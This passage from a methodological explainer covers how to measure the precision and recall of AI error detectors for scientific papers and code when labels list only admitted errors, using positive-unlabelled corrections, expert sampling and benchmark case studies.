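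Some scoring rules deal with repeats only in part. Barkallah's team count an error in their refereed proofs as found once, however many flags match it, but count every flag that matches nothing as false. Repeated false alarms therefore lower precision, but repeated correct findings do not. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a code review benchmark, uses bipartite matching, which pairs each AI comment with at most one human-flagged issue and each issue with at most one comment. Five comments about one bug then count as one match, but the tester still has to decide whether to treat the other four as false positives or as repeats.

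Labels also need merging when several describe the same error. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, use an AI model to combine reviewers' mentions of the same bug across successive rounds of code review. Each bug gets one record with its location, description, type and severity. They run the process three times, discard any task on which the results differ, and have developers check the rest.

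Knock-on errors are harder to count. If a wrong value in line 3 spoils lines 4 to 10, a detector could report one error or eight. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find faults in reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument, and also records the original error. With these labels, a tester can count only original errors when calculating precision and still measure how many later steps each one affected.

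### When a flag matches a label

The simplest matching rule, as in ArxivMathGradingBench, compares only locations. It therefore gives a detector credit for flagging the right lemma for the wrong reason. For example, a detector would get credit for reporting a nonexistent sign error in a proof whose actual mistake was to ignore one of the equations defining a set.

Location rules can also reject good flags, because people often disagree about where an error is. In a pilot by Yeadon's team, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first false step. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found little overlap between the passages that two people marked as wrong in the same texts, with F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.34 out of 1. Some of the mismatch must come from disagreement about what counted as an error, rather than where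 it was.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, use a more flexible location rule for 713 papers with errors that AI models had inserted. The detector returns passages from the paper, and a program compares them with the known faulty passages. For two passages $x$ and $y$, the basic similarity is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are their lengths in words. The program also compares runs of whole sentences, in case one passage contains the other. A score above 0.5 is a match, and so is a yes from an AI judge.

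This works for finding a quotation but not for comparing meanings. "Algorithm A is better than B" and "algorithm B is better than A" differ by two substitutions in six words, so their similarity is 0.67 and they would count as a match. To stop detectors from highlighting everything, Xi's team also allowed at most ten passages per paper and limited their length. The number of passages counted affects the ranking. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and Grok 4 tied at 16.3% when only their top three passages counted, but with ten passages DeepSeek found 35.2% of the errors and Grok 23.4%.

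Matching the descriptions avoids crediting a detector that gives the wrong reason, but the same fault can be described in very different ways. One labelled bug in CR-Bench-v2 makes Django, a web framework, crash when a developer deletes a certain database index, because a search also picks up unique constraints on the same columns. One reviewer might report the crash and another the overly broad search, and both would be right even though their descriptions shared few words.

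The most generous option accepts any flag that describes logically the same fault as the label. A useful test is whether one repair would fix what both describe. Strict logical equivalence is less useful because all false statements are equivalent in classical logic. Some cases can still be hard to judge, such as when a detector gives a valid counterexample to a theorem but the label names the faulty step in its proof. The counterexample shows that the theorem is false, but an author would still have to find the faulty step.

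Suppose that 34 of the 500 hypothetical flags have the right place and the right fault, 14 have the right place but a different fault, and six have the right fault but a different place. Each of these flags concerns a different admitted error.

| Invented numbers | Matched flags | Recall on admitted errors | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same place** | 48 | 48% | 9.6% |
| **Same place and same fault** | 34 | 34% | 6.8% |
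| **Same fault, in any place** | 40 | 40% | 8.0% |

The last rule, which gives the 40 matches used so far, is usually the best choice for measuring detection, with location scored separately. Partial matches can also have their own score. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI recommenders notice faulty requests, gives two points for the correct cause, one for a related but incomplete or imprecise explanation, and none for an unrelated one. With a scale like this, the tester has to decide in advance whether one point counts as a match.

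Comparing meanings takes judgement, so most large tests use an AI model to do it. Even two human annotators in the FLAWS study disagreed on 32 of 285 decisions (11%) about whether a detector had found a known error. Kumar reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for the main AI judge and 0.616 in a check with a second judge. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers and lists misaligned or uncalibrated measures among the field's main weaknesses.

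### The Paper Assistant Tool on SPOT

A June 2026 test of Google's Paper Assistant Tool shows how much can change between two scores on nominally the same benchmark. The tool divides a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computing time, has AI agents review each section with access to the full paper, and merges their reports. The Google team tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, with 29 errors in equations or proofs.

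Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%) in a single pass, and the Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). An AI grader judged whether each report contained a fault logically equivalent to the label, and one of the authors checked every grade. With so few errors, the percentages are rough (a 95% interval for the tool runs from about 74% to 96%). But both systems faced the same papers and the same grader, so the ten-error difference is good evidence that what the tool adds to the model helps.

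The comparison with SPOT's original best score, 21.1% for o3, is much weaker. The Google team list that score beside their own but warn that the two are not directly comparable because, they say, SPOT's grader required exact keyword matches. Son's team describe SPOT's rule differently, saying that the location had to match and that GPT-4.1 checked the description. Under either version of SPOT's rule, a correct flag could fail and still pass under Google's.

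The papers also differ, because SPOT's original score includes those with duplicated or manipulated figures, a category in which o3 found nothing even in four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors within four attempts. That isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 55.2% either, since four attempts are more generous than one, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent jump comes from leaving out figure errors.

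The Google team report no precision for this test, though they explain why it matters. If a model lists ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time, a person would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find one critical error. Their tool merges duplicates and searches the web to remove false claims, but the recall figures do not measure how many false flags remain. A longer report also gives a lenient grader more chances to find a match.

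### Labelled defects and other useful comments

CR-Bench-v2 deals with incomplete labels by giving comments that miss the labelled defect a chance to count. Its main test uses 174 code changes, each with one known bug that developers later fixed. An AI judge puts every review comment into one of three classes: a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Pereira's team then report the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds, which is recall on the labels, and a usefulness rate:

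$$U = \frac{H + S}{R}$$

Here $H$ is the number of hits, $S$ the number of valid suggestions and $R$ the number of all comments. The two scores can differ widely. On average across three judges, Google's commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the known bugs, but 78.0% of its comments were useful. GPT-5-mini, after revising its own reviews, found 33.7% of the bugs, and 72.6% of its comments were useful.

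The usefulness rate depends heavily on the judge. These are the scores for the same GPT-5-mini comments:

| AI judge | Known bugs found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 37.4% | 97.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 28.2% | 78.5% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 35.6% | 41.7% |

The judges differ by 9 percentage points on the known bugs and by 56 on usefulness. Which reviewer ranks as more useful also depends on the judge. DeepSeek rates Gemini Code Assist 16 points above GPT-5-mini, while Claude rates it slightly below.

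The wording of the judge's instructions matters just as much. GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments useful under the standard "balanced" instructions, 94.3% under strict ones and 35.4% under ones meant to be lenient. The balanced instructions tell the judge to label a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, and as valid otherwise, which may explain the 99.1%. The share of known bugs found varied much less, between 23.6% and 31.0%.

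Three human experts sorted 60 comments into the same classes and often disagreed, with pairs of experts agreeing on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude agreed with the majority of experts on 71.7%. It did best on clear hits, and its most common mistake was to downgrade a hit to a valid suggestion.

Even with a perfect judge, the usefulness rate would not be true precision. Valid suggestions include correct reports of other bugs, but also advice on style, speed and maintenance that doesn't identify a mistake. To measure true precision, a tester would need to separate the real but unlabelled errors from the advice.

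## Estimating precision from the partial labels alone

Without a reliable judge for the unmatched flags, a tester can still estimate how many are right by making an assumption about which errors get admitted. The method comes from research on *positive-unlabelled* data, in which some positive cases are known and every other case may be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, where a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have gone to a doctor. In a test of an error detector, the admitted errors are the known positives, and everything else in the papers is unlabelled.

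### Dividing by the admission rate

The main formula makes the strong assumption that admitted errors are a random sample of all real errors. If this holds, a detector that finds 40% of the admitted errors should find about 40% of the unadmitted ones too.

Let $L$ be the number of admitted errors, $m$ the number of matched flags and $n$ the number of all flags. At an admission rate of $c$, the papers contain $L/c$ real errors in total. The detector finds a share $m/L$ of them. If no two flags report the same error, then

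$$\text{real flags} = \frac{m}{L}\times\frac{L}{c} = \frac{m}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{true precision} = \frac{m/c}{n} = \frac{\text{apparent precision}}{c}$$

Suppose $c$ is 15% in the invented example. The 100 papers then contain 667 real errors, of which 567 are unadmitted. The detector's 40 matches imply 40/0.15 = 267 correct flags, so its true precision is 267/500, or 53%, instead of the apparent 8%.

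A rough estimate of $c$ can be enough for a decision. At the costs assumed earlier, a detector needs precision above 18%, and by the formula this detector exceeds that for any $c$ below 44%. Detector B raises 1,000 more flags than detector A and matches 15 more admitted errors. At $c$ = 15%, those 15 matches imply 100 correct flags among the extra 1,000. This is well below the 182 needed, so the team should keep using A.

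These figures are uncertain because 100 admitted errors are a small sample. A found 40 of them, so the 95% interval for its recall is about 31% to 50%, which puts its true precision between 41% and 66% even if $c$ is exactly 15%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a program that scans records of AI agents' work, in which 100 labelled positives are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points.

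### Correcting whole performance curves

Some detectors score how suspicious each item looks, and the user sets the score threshold for flagging an item. A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at every threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of sound items flagged. A ROC curve therefore needs a fixed list of items, such as paragraphs.

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) estimates both curves from the ranking of items by score. If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, the hidden positives should be spread through the ranking in the same way. Suppose the 100 papers have 5,000 paragraphs, and every error and every flag is in a different paragraph. At the threshold that produces 500 flags, 40% of the admitted errors are flagged. About 40%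 of the 567 hidden errors, or 227, should be flagged too. Subtracting these and the 40 flagged admitted errors from the 500 flags leaves 233 false flags among 4,333 sound paragraphs, a false positive rate of 5.4%. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the whole curve.

The method requires the share of unlabelled items that are positive, here 567 of 4,900, or 11.6%. Knowing this share is equivalent to knowing $c$. If a tester can only give a range for the share, the low end gives a lower bound on the curve and the high end gives an upper bound, as long as the detector ranks items better than chance. Claesen's team also resample the known positives to allow for chance variation. They tested the method on 40,000 items from a forest-cover dataset, half of them positive, with labels for 1,000 random positives. The estimated curves were close to the true ones, although the precision-recall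 curve was sensitive to mistakes in the assumed share.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also allow for labels that are wrong. An author might rewrite a sound lemma, for instance, and a search of revision notes might record the change as a corrected error. Their method needs two numbers: the share $h$ of unlabelled items that are real errors, and the share $b$ of labelled items that are. Let $t$ be the share of labelled items that the detector flags and $s$ the share of unlabelled items that it flags. Both are mixtures of the true recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$:

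$$t = br + (1-b)f \qquad\qquad s = hr + (1-h)f$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$r = \frac{(1-h)t - (1-b)s}{b-h} \qquad\qquad f = \frac{bs - ht}{b-h}$$

In the invented example, $t$ is 40% and $s$ is 460/4,900, or 9.4%. If 10 of the 100 labels are wrong and there are still 567 hidden errors, recall is 44% instead of 40%, and true precision is 58% instead of 53%. The wrong labels made the detector look worse because they marked sound paragraphs, which it rarely flags, and each one counted as a miss.

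Jain and colleagues tested the correction on 12 public datasets in which up to a quarter of the labels were wrong. It worked well when they supplied the true values of $h$ and $b$, but was riskier when they estimated them from the data. In the Bank dataset, 9.5% of the unlabelled items were positive. Without correction, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative) was off by 0.042. Correcting with the true values reduced the error to 0.007, but correcting with estimated ones increased it to at least 0.088. The same could happen in error detection, where positives are probably also a small share of the items.

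### Why the labels cannot reveal the admission rate

The matches alone cannot determine $c$. If $c$ is 100%, the papers contain only the 100 admitted errors, and 460 of the 500 flags are false. If $c$ is 8%, they contain 1,250 errors, and every flag is correct. We would expect 40 matches in both cases. As Bekker and Davis explain, labels can be scarce because positives are rare or because few positives get labelled, and we cannot distinguish the two from the data without a further assumption.

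Under the random-sample assumption, $c$ must be at least 8%, because precision would otherwise exceed 100%. A smaller group of flags can give a higher minimum, because the expected share of matches in any group is at most $c$, and equals $c$ only if every flag in the group is correct. Suppose that 14 of the 100 highest-scoring flags match an admitted error. Then $c$ is at least about 14%, and A's true precision is at most 8/14, or 57%. Bekker and Davis describe an algorithm, TIcE, that searches for the group with the highest minimum. The estimated minimum can be too high by chance, since a result of 14 in 100 is compatible with a rate as low as 8.5%, and picking the best of many groups exaggerates it further.

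To get an estimate instead of a minimum, the tester must assume that some identifiable group contains only real errors. Arithmetic mistakes confirmed by a computer are a good candidate. If a program confirms 60 wrong totals and nine of them are on the admitted list, $c$ is 15% for wrong totals. It is 15% for all errors only if authors admit wrong totals as often as they admit faulty proofs or bad study designs, which seems doubtful. Bekker and Davis found that researchers had mostly compared such methods on artificial data under ideal conditions, so it was unclear which works best in practice.

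Another option is to take $c$ from an outside source. Claesen's team point out that the rate of diabetes is known from published research even when a set of health records misses many cases. No equally reliable rate exists for mistakes in papers. The stroke-research audit suggests that $c$ is about 5%, counting only the notices that journals issued independently of the audit, but using that value for detector A gives an estimated precision of 160%, which is impossible. Jain and colleagues treat impossible results as a sign that an assumption may have failed. Here, either authors in the invented test admit more of their errors than the stroke researchers did, or A is better at finding admitted errors than unadmitted ones. Having experts judge a random sample of the unmatched flags would avoid the guesswork.

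### Admitted errors are not a random sample

The formula can still work if admitted errors are unusual in some ways, as long as the detector finds the same share of them as of unadmitted errors. For example, if authors in one field admit more mistakes but the detector works equally well in every field, the estimate is still sound. The estimate can be wrong when the same property affects both admission and detection.

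Medical data allow an unusually direct test of the random-sample assumption. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares blood results with recorded diagnoses and prescriptions for 186,449 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor had asked for it. There was no record of the disease for 19% of people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 32% for kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

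The missing records were far from random. Jeong and colleagues used information from before enrolment, such as age and visits to a doctor, to predict who would have a record. Among people with diabetes-range blood sugar, 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance had a record, compared with 98% of the tenth with the highest. Severity mattered as well. Doctors recognized 23% of the mildest unrecorded anaemia cases within five years, but 54% of the most severe. (A single blood test is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline result does not need one.)

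No one has checked an entire scientific literature in this way, but the same pattern is likely, since minor and disputed mistakes rarely lead to a correction. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled positives are often the more obvious ones. Detectors may also do better on such errors, as GPT-5.2 did on high-severity bugs in the code review test by Pereira's team. If admitted errors are more serious and easier to prove, recall on them will probably overstate recall on the rest, and dividing by $c$ will overstate precision.

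Dividing by $c$ can also bias the estimate the other way, giving a precision that is too low. For example, a detector that recalculates every total in every table could be excellent at finding small slips that no author bothers to correct, but mediocre at finding the deep flaws that lead to retractions.

A tester can allow for either bias with one more number. Let $k$ be the detector's recall on unadmitted errors divided by its recall on admitted ones. Then

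$$\text{true precision} = \text{apparent precision}\times\left(1 + k\,\frac{1-c}{c}\right)$$

With $k$ = 1, this is the same as dividing by $c$. If detector A finds 40% of the admitted errors but only 20% of the unadmitted ones, $k$ is 0.5. A then finds 113 of the 567 unadmitted errors, and its true precision is 153/500, or 31%, instead of the 53% estimated with $k$ = 1.

Since the labels reveal neither $c$ nor $k$, an honest report gives results for a range of plausible values:

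| Invented numbers: true precision of detector A | Finds 40% of unadmitted errors | Finds 20% | Finds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of errors admitted** | 80% | 44% | 26% |
| **15% admitted** | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| **20% admitted** | 40% | 24% | 16% |
| **30% admitted** | 27% | 17% | 13% |

The range from 13% to 80% is too wide to be much use as a measurement, but it is more useful when compared with the break-even point of 18%. Detector A is worth using if at least 51 of its 460 unmatched flags are correct. With 15% of errors admitted, it would need to find 9% of the unadmitted errors, which is less than a quarter of its recall on admitted ones. The tester can then judge whether the detector could plausibly be that much worse on unadmitted errors, which is easier than judging a precision figure.

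The earlier conclusion about detector B also depends on $k$. Its 1,000 extra flags find 15% of the admitted errors. They would be worth reading if they also found at least 167 of the 567 unadmitted errors, or 29%, which is about twice the rate for admitted errors. This is possible if most of the extra flags concern minor slips.

### When missing labels reverse a ranking

Many testers only want to know which of two detectors is better. Apparent precision ranks them correctly, apart from chance, if $k$ is the same for both. Suppose one detector finds 40% of admitted errors and 20% of unadmitted ones, and the other finds 30% and 15%. Both favour admitted errors to the same degree, so the missing labels lower both apparent precisions by the same factor.

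The ranking can reverse when the detectors are good at different things. Suppose that detector A specializes in broken central arguments, and a new detector, C, specializes in inconsistent numbers:

| Invented numbers | Detector A | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags** | 500 | 500 |
| **Admitted errors found** | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| **Unadmitted errors found** | 113 of 567 | 227 of 567 |
| **Apparent precision** | 8% | 6% |
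| **True precision** | 31% | 51% |

A looks better on the labels, but C's flags are right much more often. (A team that cares mainly about fatal flaws might still prefer A, which is a reason to report results by severity.)

Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024), in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation*, showed in a simulation that a fairly small share of missing labels can reverse the ranking of two programs. They gave each of 20,000 simulated genes a protein measurement and a gene activity measurement. The protein measurement better predicted which genes cause a disease, so a program using only that measurement beat one using only gene activity. The team then removed labels from some disease genes, mostly those with low gene activity. The weaker program now scored higher, although only 13.5% of the disease genes had lost their labels. In a test built on admitted errors,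 the share of errors without labels could easily be 80% or more.

In the Biobank study, Jeong and colleagues trained models on four kinds of label to pick out people with undiagnosed anaemia. The model trained on diagnoses made within five years ranked first at predicting later diagnoses but last at identifying people whose blood was already in the anaemia range, because it had partly learned who gets diagnosed. A detector trained on retractions and corrections might likewise learn what authors admit, and it would score higher for doing so on a test that uses the same kind of labels.

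A bigger test set does not solve this problem. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, studied models that fill gaps in databases of facts. One question asked which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics, and the answer key listed only swimming and sailing. The model ranked four other sports above them, including boxing and water polo. It lost marks for this, although all four were correct. Its score on the question rose from 20% to 82% after the researchers added the missing answers. Their mathematical analysis shows that when the gaps in the key are related to what a model finds, the average score itself can favour the wrong model, and adding more questions then only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

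**Combined scores.** Even if the labels are a random sample, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can mislead because it tends to favour detectors that report few flags. Suppose a cautious version of A reports only its 100 highest-scoring flags, 14 of which match. Its apparent F1 is 14.0%, slightly above the full version's 13.3%. If 15% of errors are admitted at random, the true F1 is 24% for the cautious version and 46% for the full one. *From Lazy to Prolific* (2024) reports a case from product labelling, where the answer key was sparse. The model with the highest F1 score produced only three phrases on average when asked for ten.

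A developer who sets the flagging threshold by maximizing F1 on admitted errors may therefore choose the wrong one. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, proved that two other measures, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, have the same best threshold with and without the missing labels. Both measures need a fixed list of items, but Bekker and Davis describe a score that works for flags, which is the square of the recall on admitted errors divided by the number of flags. This score is proportional to true precision times true recall, so a tester can use it to rank detectors without knowing $c$. It correctly ranks the full version of A above the cautious one. But, as Wang and colleagues warn, it also fails if the labelled cases are unrepresentative.

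### Weighting errors by their chance of admission

Since about 2018, researchers have developed methods that let the chance of a label, called the *propensity*, vary from case to case. If a type of error has a 10% chance of being admitted, each match of that type counts as ten correct flags. The tester adds up these weighted counts instead of dividing the total number of matches by a single $c$.

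Suppose that authors admit 40% of severe errors and 8% of minor ones, and that 34 of A's 40 matches are severe and six are minor:

$$\text{real flags} = \frac{34}{0.40} + \frac{6}{0.08} = 85 + 75 = 160 \qquad\qquad \text{true precision} = \frac{160}{500} = 32\%$$

If the admitted list contains 60 severe and 40 minor errors, the papers contain 150 severe and 500 minor ones, and the overall admission rate is about 15%. Dividing by this overall rate would have given 52%. The weighted estimate is lower because it accounts for A's poor performance on minor errors, which are most of the total. It still depends on admission being random within each group.

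The weights make the estimate unstable. One more match on a minor error would raise the estimated precision by 2.5 percentage points, and there are only six such matches. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same two difficulties in recommender systems, where results depend heavily on accurate propensities and the weighting adds a lot of random variation. In simulations for *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021), the corrected estimates of recall sometimes varied so much that the uncorrected, biased estimate was closest to the truth.

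Finding the propensities is harder still. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) includes an identity that shows why. For items with features $x$,

$$\text{propensity}(x) = \frac{\text{chance that an item is labelled, given } x}{\text{chance that an item is positive, given } x}$$

A tester can estimate the numerator of the fraction by counting labels. The denominator is the chance that such an item is a real error, which is what the test was meant to estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting is impossible for disease genes because nobody knows what the full set of them looks like.

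In *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, Kumar and Lambert (2024) sort the labelled positives into clusters of similar cases and estimate the number of hidden positives for each cluster separately. This allows admission rates to differ between types of error, such as severe and minor errors, or broken proofs and wrong totals. However, every type of positive has to appear among the labels. If authors never admit a certain type of mistake, the method has no examples of it and will often underestimate the total number of mistakes.

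*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) lets the tester choose how much extra weight to give to rarely mentioned facts. In its tests of two leading models, one was better in most popularity groups, but the other had the higher overall score because it did well on popular facts. Choosing the weights by hand shows whether a ranking depends on the easy, well-covered cases, but it does not reveal either model's true precision. A tester could check an error detector for the same dependence by reporting its recall separately for severe and minor errors, or for widely read and obscure papers.

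Jeong and colleagues could estimate propensities properly because they had a blood test for everyone. Correcting a model with these propensities helped find more cases of kidney disease and anaemia, but training directly on the blood tests worked as well or better. When they used blood tests from only a random 10% of the people in the training data, direct training was again better for anaemia and about equal to the correction for diabetes and kidney disease. Independent checks on a random sample were therefore at least as useful for training a model directly as for repairing the biased labels.

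## Having experts judge a sample of unmatched flags

Experts can check an error detector independently by reading a random sample of its unmatched flags and deciding which ones point to real mistakes. The tester then doesn't have to assume anything about which errors authors admit. The experts will sometimes be wrong, but the calculations below treat their verdicts as correct.

### Drawing the sample

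Before anyone judges a flag, the tester saves the full list of flags, the detector's version and its instructions. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to rerun the detector or drop an embarrassing type of flag once the verdicts come in. A random number generator then picks which unmatched flags to judge. Experts who choose for themselves may prefer flags that look interesting or are quick to settle, and those may be right more or less often than the rest. Matched flags need no verdict because the author has already admitted the mistake.

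The experts should not know which detector raised a flag or how confident it was. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used similar blinding to test four AI systems on ten research-level mathematics problems. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions. The editors gave each solution an animal name, such as Ocelot, and did not reveal which system had written it. When referees were unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions, the editors asked whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix. A similarly concrete question would also help experts rate the severity of a flag.

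Suppose that experts judge 92 of the 460 unmatched flags in the invented example and confirm 46 of them. Half of the unmatched flags are then probably right, which makes 230, and the 40 matched flags are right too:

$$\text{true precision} \approx \frac{40 + 460\times\frac{46}{92}}{500} = \frac{270}{500} = 54\%$$

The margin of error for a 95% interval is

$$1.96 \times \frac{460}{500} \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{92}\times\left(1-\frac{92}{460}\right)} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

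The fraction 460/500 appears because only the unmatched flags are uncertain, and the last factor shrinks the margin because the experts have already judged a fifth of those flags. True precision is therefore between about 46% and 62%. With the labels alone, the plausible range was 13% to 80%.

Deciding whether to use the detector takes even less work. If experts judged only 20 flags and confirmed ten, the interval would be about 34% to 74%, still well above the break-even point of 18%.

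### Sampling some kinds of flag more heavily

A simple random sample may contain too few flags of the most important kind. The tester can avoid this by *stratifying*, which means dividing the flags into groups and sampling each group separately. The groups must be based on facts known before the judging, such as the paper's field or the detector's own ratings of severity and confidence. Subject matter is a good basis because false-alarm rates can differ greatly between subjects, as they did in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*.

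If the groups have different sampling rates, the tester has to weight the results back. Let $M$ be the number of matched flags and $N$ the number of all flags. Group $h$ contains $N_h$ unmatched flags, of which experts judge $n_h$ and confirm $k_h$. Then

$$\text{true precision} \approx \frac{M + \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}}{N}$$

Suppose that the detector rated 60 of the 460 unmatched flags as serious and 400 as minor, and that the tester has experts judge most of the serious ones:

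| Invented numbers | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmatched flags** | 60 | 400 |
| **Judged** | 42 | 50 |
| **Confirmed** | 14 | 32 |
| **Estimated real mistakes** | 20 | 256 |

The experts again confirm 46 of 92 flags, but true precision is now (40 + 20 + 256)/500, or 63%. A tester who forgot the weights would report 54%, because serious flags are less reliable and make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full list.

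Sampling serious flags more heavily widens the margin of error on overall precision from 8 to 10 points, because the experts judge fewer of the minor flags, which make up most of the total. But it gives the tester a better estimate for the serious unmatched flags: about 33% are right, plus or minus 8 points. A sample in proportion to group size would have included only about 12 serious flags, with a margin of roughly 25 points.

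### Several flags from one paper

Flags from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. A faulty conversion from PDF to text can produce several false flags in one paper, and a careless author can make several real mistakes. Five flags from one paper therefore carry less information about the detector than five flags from five papers. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by

$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

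where $b$ is the average number of judged flags per paper and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts within a paper. If experts judge every unmatched flag in 20 randomly chosen papers, they again judge about 92 flags, or 4.6 per paper. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1.72 times as large and the margin grows from 8 to 11 points.

| Invented numbers: margin of error | For these 500 flags | For new papers of the same kind |
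|---|---|---|
| **92 flags drawn individually** | 8 points | 10 points |
| **All flags in 20 papers** | 11 points | 12 points |

A tester who draws flags individually doesn't need to correct for clustering if they only want the precision of these 500 flags. But most readers want to know how the detector will do on other papers. The 100 papers are then a sample too, so the margin of error grows under either design.

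Sampling whole papers may still be better, because an expert often has to read much of a paper to judge a single flag. Drawing 92 flags individually would spread them over about 64 papers, so the experts would have to read three times as many papers to get a somewhat narrower interval.

The tester can also find the margin without guessing a correlation, by *bootstrapping* whole papers. A computer draws 100 papers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps every flag and verdict from each. It recalculates precision, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) resample search queries this way 10,000 times in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*. Resampling individual flags would wrongly treat flags from the same paper as unrelated.

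### A hand check of 316 flags

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of their GPT-5 checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They sampled whole papers, drawing 60 at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, then divided them randomly among themselves and judged every flag. If the verdicts were independent, the confidence interval would be about 79% to 87%. A correlation of 0.2 within papers would widen it to about 78% to 89%.

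The team called 86 of the mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change some of a paper's results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. In one paper on optimal control, an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, on neural networks for graphs, the checker objected to a step in a proof, and the human reviewer then found a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false. In a typical minor mistake, a paper's text gave 500 optimization steps but its table gave 1,000.

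The checker's severity ratings were only a rough guide. Human reviewers rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. The checker rated 76 as substantive, and 62 of those were among the reviewers' 86. Someone who read only the flags that the checker called substantive would have missed the other 24, or 28%. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about severity, so the 86 is less certain than the 263.

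Most of the 53 false flags came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker then reported a correct convergence rate as wrong. Bianchi's team found conversion errors fairly easy to recognize from the checker's explanations, so readers may lose little time to false flags of this kind.

Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers in the full study had a potentially substantive flag, so nobody checked flags in the other 73%. If flags in those papers were right only 60% of the time, overall precision would be about 67%. Precision could also exceed 83.2% if minor flags are easier to get right. Checking a few dozen flags from the remaining papers would have settled this. The team also stood to benefit from a high figure.

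To measure recall, the team planted errors in five papers its members had co-written. They made three copies of each paper and put six errors in each copy, for 90 errors in total, then ran the checker three times on every copy. It found 60% of the errors on average. Recall was highest for mathematics and formulas (67%) and lowest for cross-references (54%). The team invented these errors, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

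### Why the result differs so much from SPOT's

SPOT's best model had a precision of 6.1%. It is tempting to blame the missing labels for the whole gap, but the two tests differ in several other ways:

| | Bianchi's study | SPOT's best result |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 83.2% | 6.1% |
| **Model** | GPT-5 | o3 |
| **Filtering** | a second run deletes likely false alarms | none |
| **Papers** | AI research with a potentially substantive flag | several sciences, each paper with an admitted error |
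| **What counts as an error** | any objective mistake | an error that undermines the paper's validity |
| **Who decides** | the study's authors | GPT-4.1, by comparison with the admitted errors |

Precision depends heavily on what counts as an error. If only the 86 substantive mistakes counted, the precision of Bianchi's checker would fall from 83% to 27% (86/316).

Incomplete labels could lower apparent precision further. SPOT has 1.1 admitted errors per paper. At that rate, Bianchi's 60 papers would have 66 labelled errors, so at most 21% of the checker's 316 flags could match one. If the checker found 60% of the labelled errors, as it did with the planted errors, about 40 flags would match and apparent precision would be about 13%. A stricter threshold and incomplete labels could therefore account for most of the gap between 83% and 6%.

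o3's true precision may still have been far below 83%. In SPOT's case studies, specialists rejected most of the flags they discussed, so o3 probably raised many more false alarms than Bianchi's checker did. The filtering step may also have helped a lot, but Bianchi's team don't give a separate precision for the first run. To separate the causes, someone would have to run both detectors on the same papers and have the same experts judge the flags without knowing which detector raised them.

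### When referees supply the list of errors

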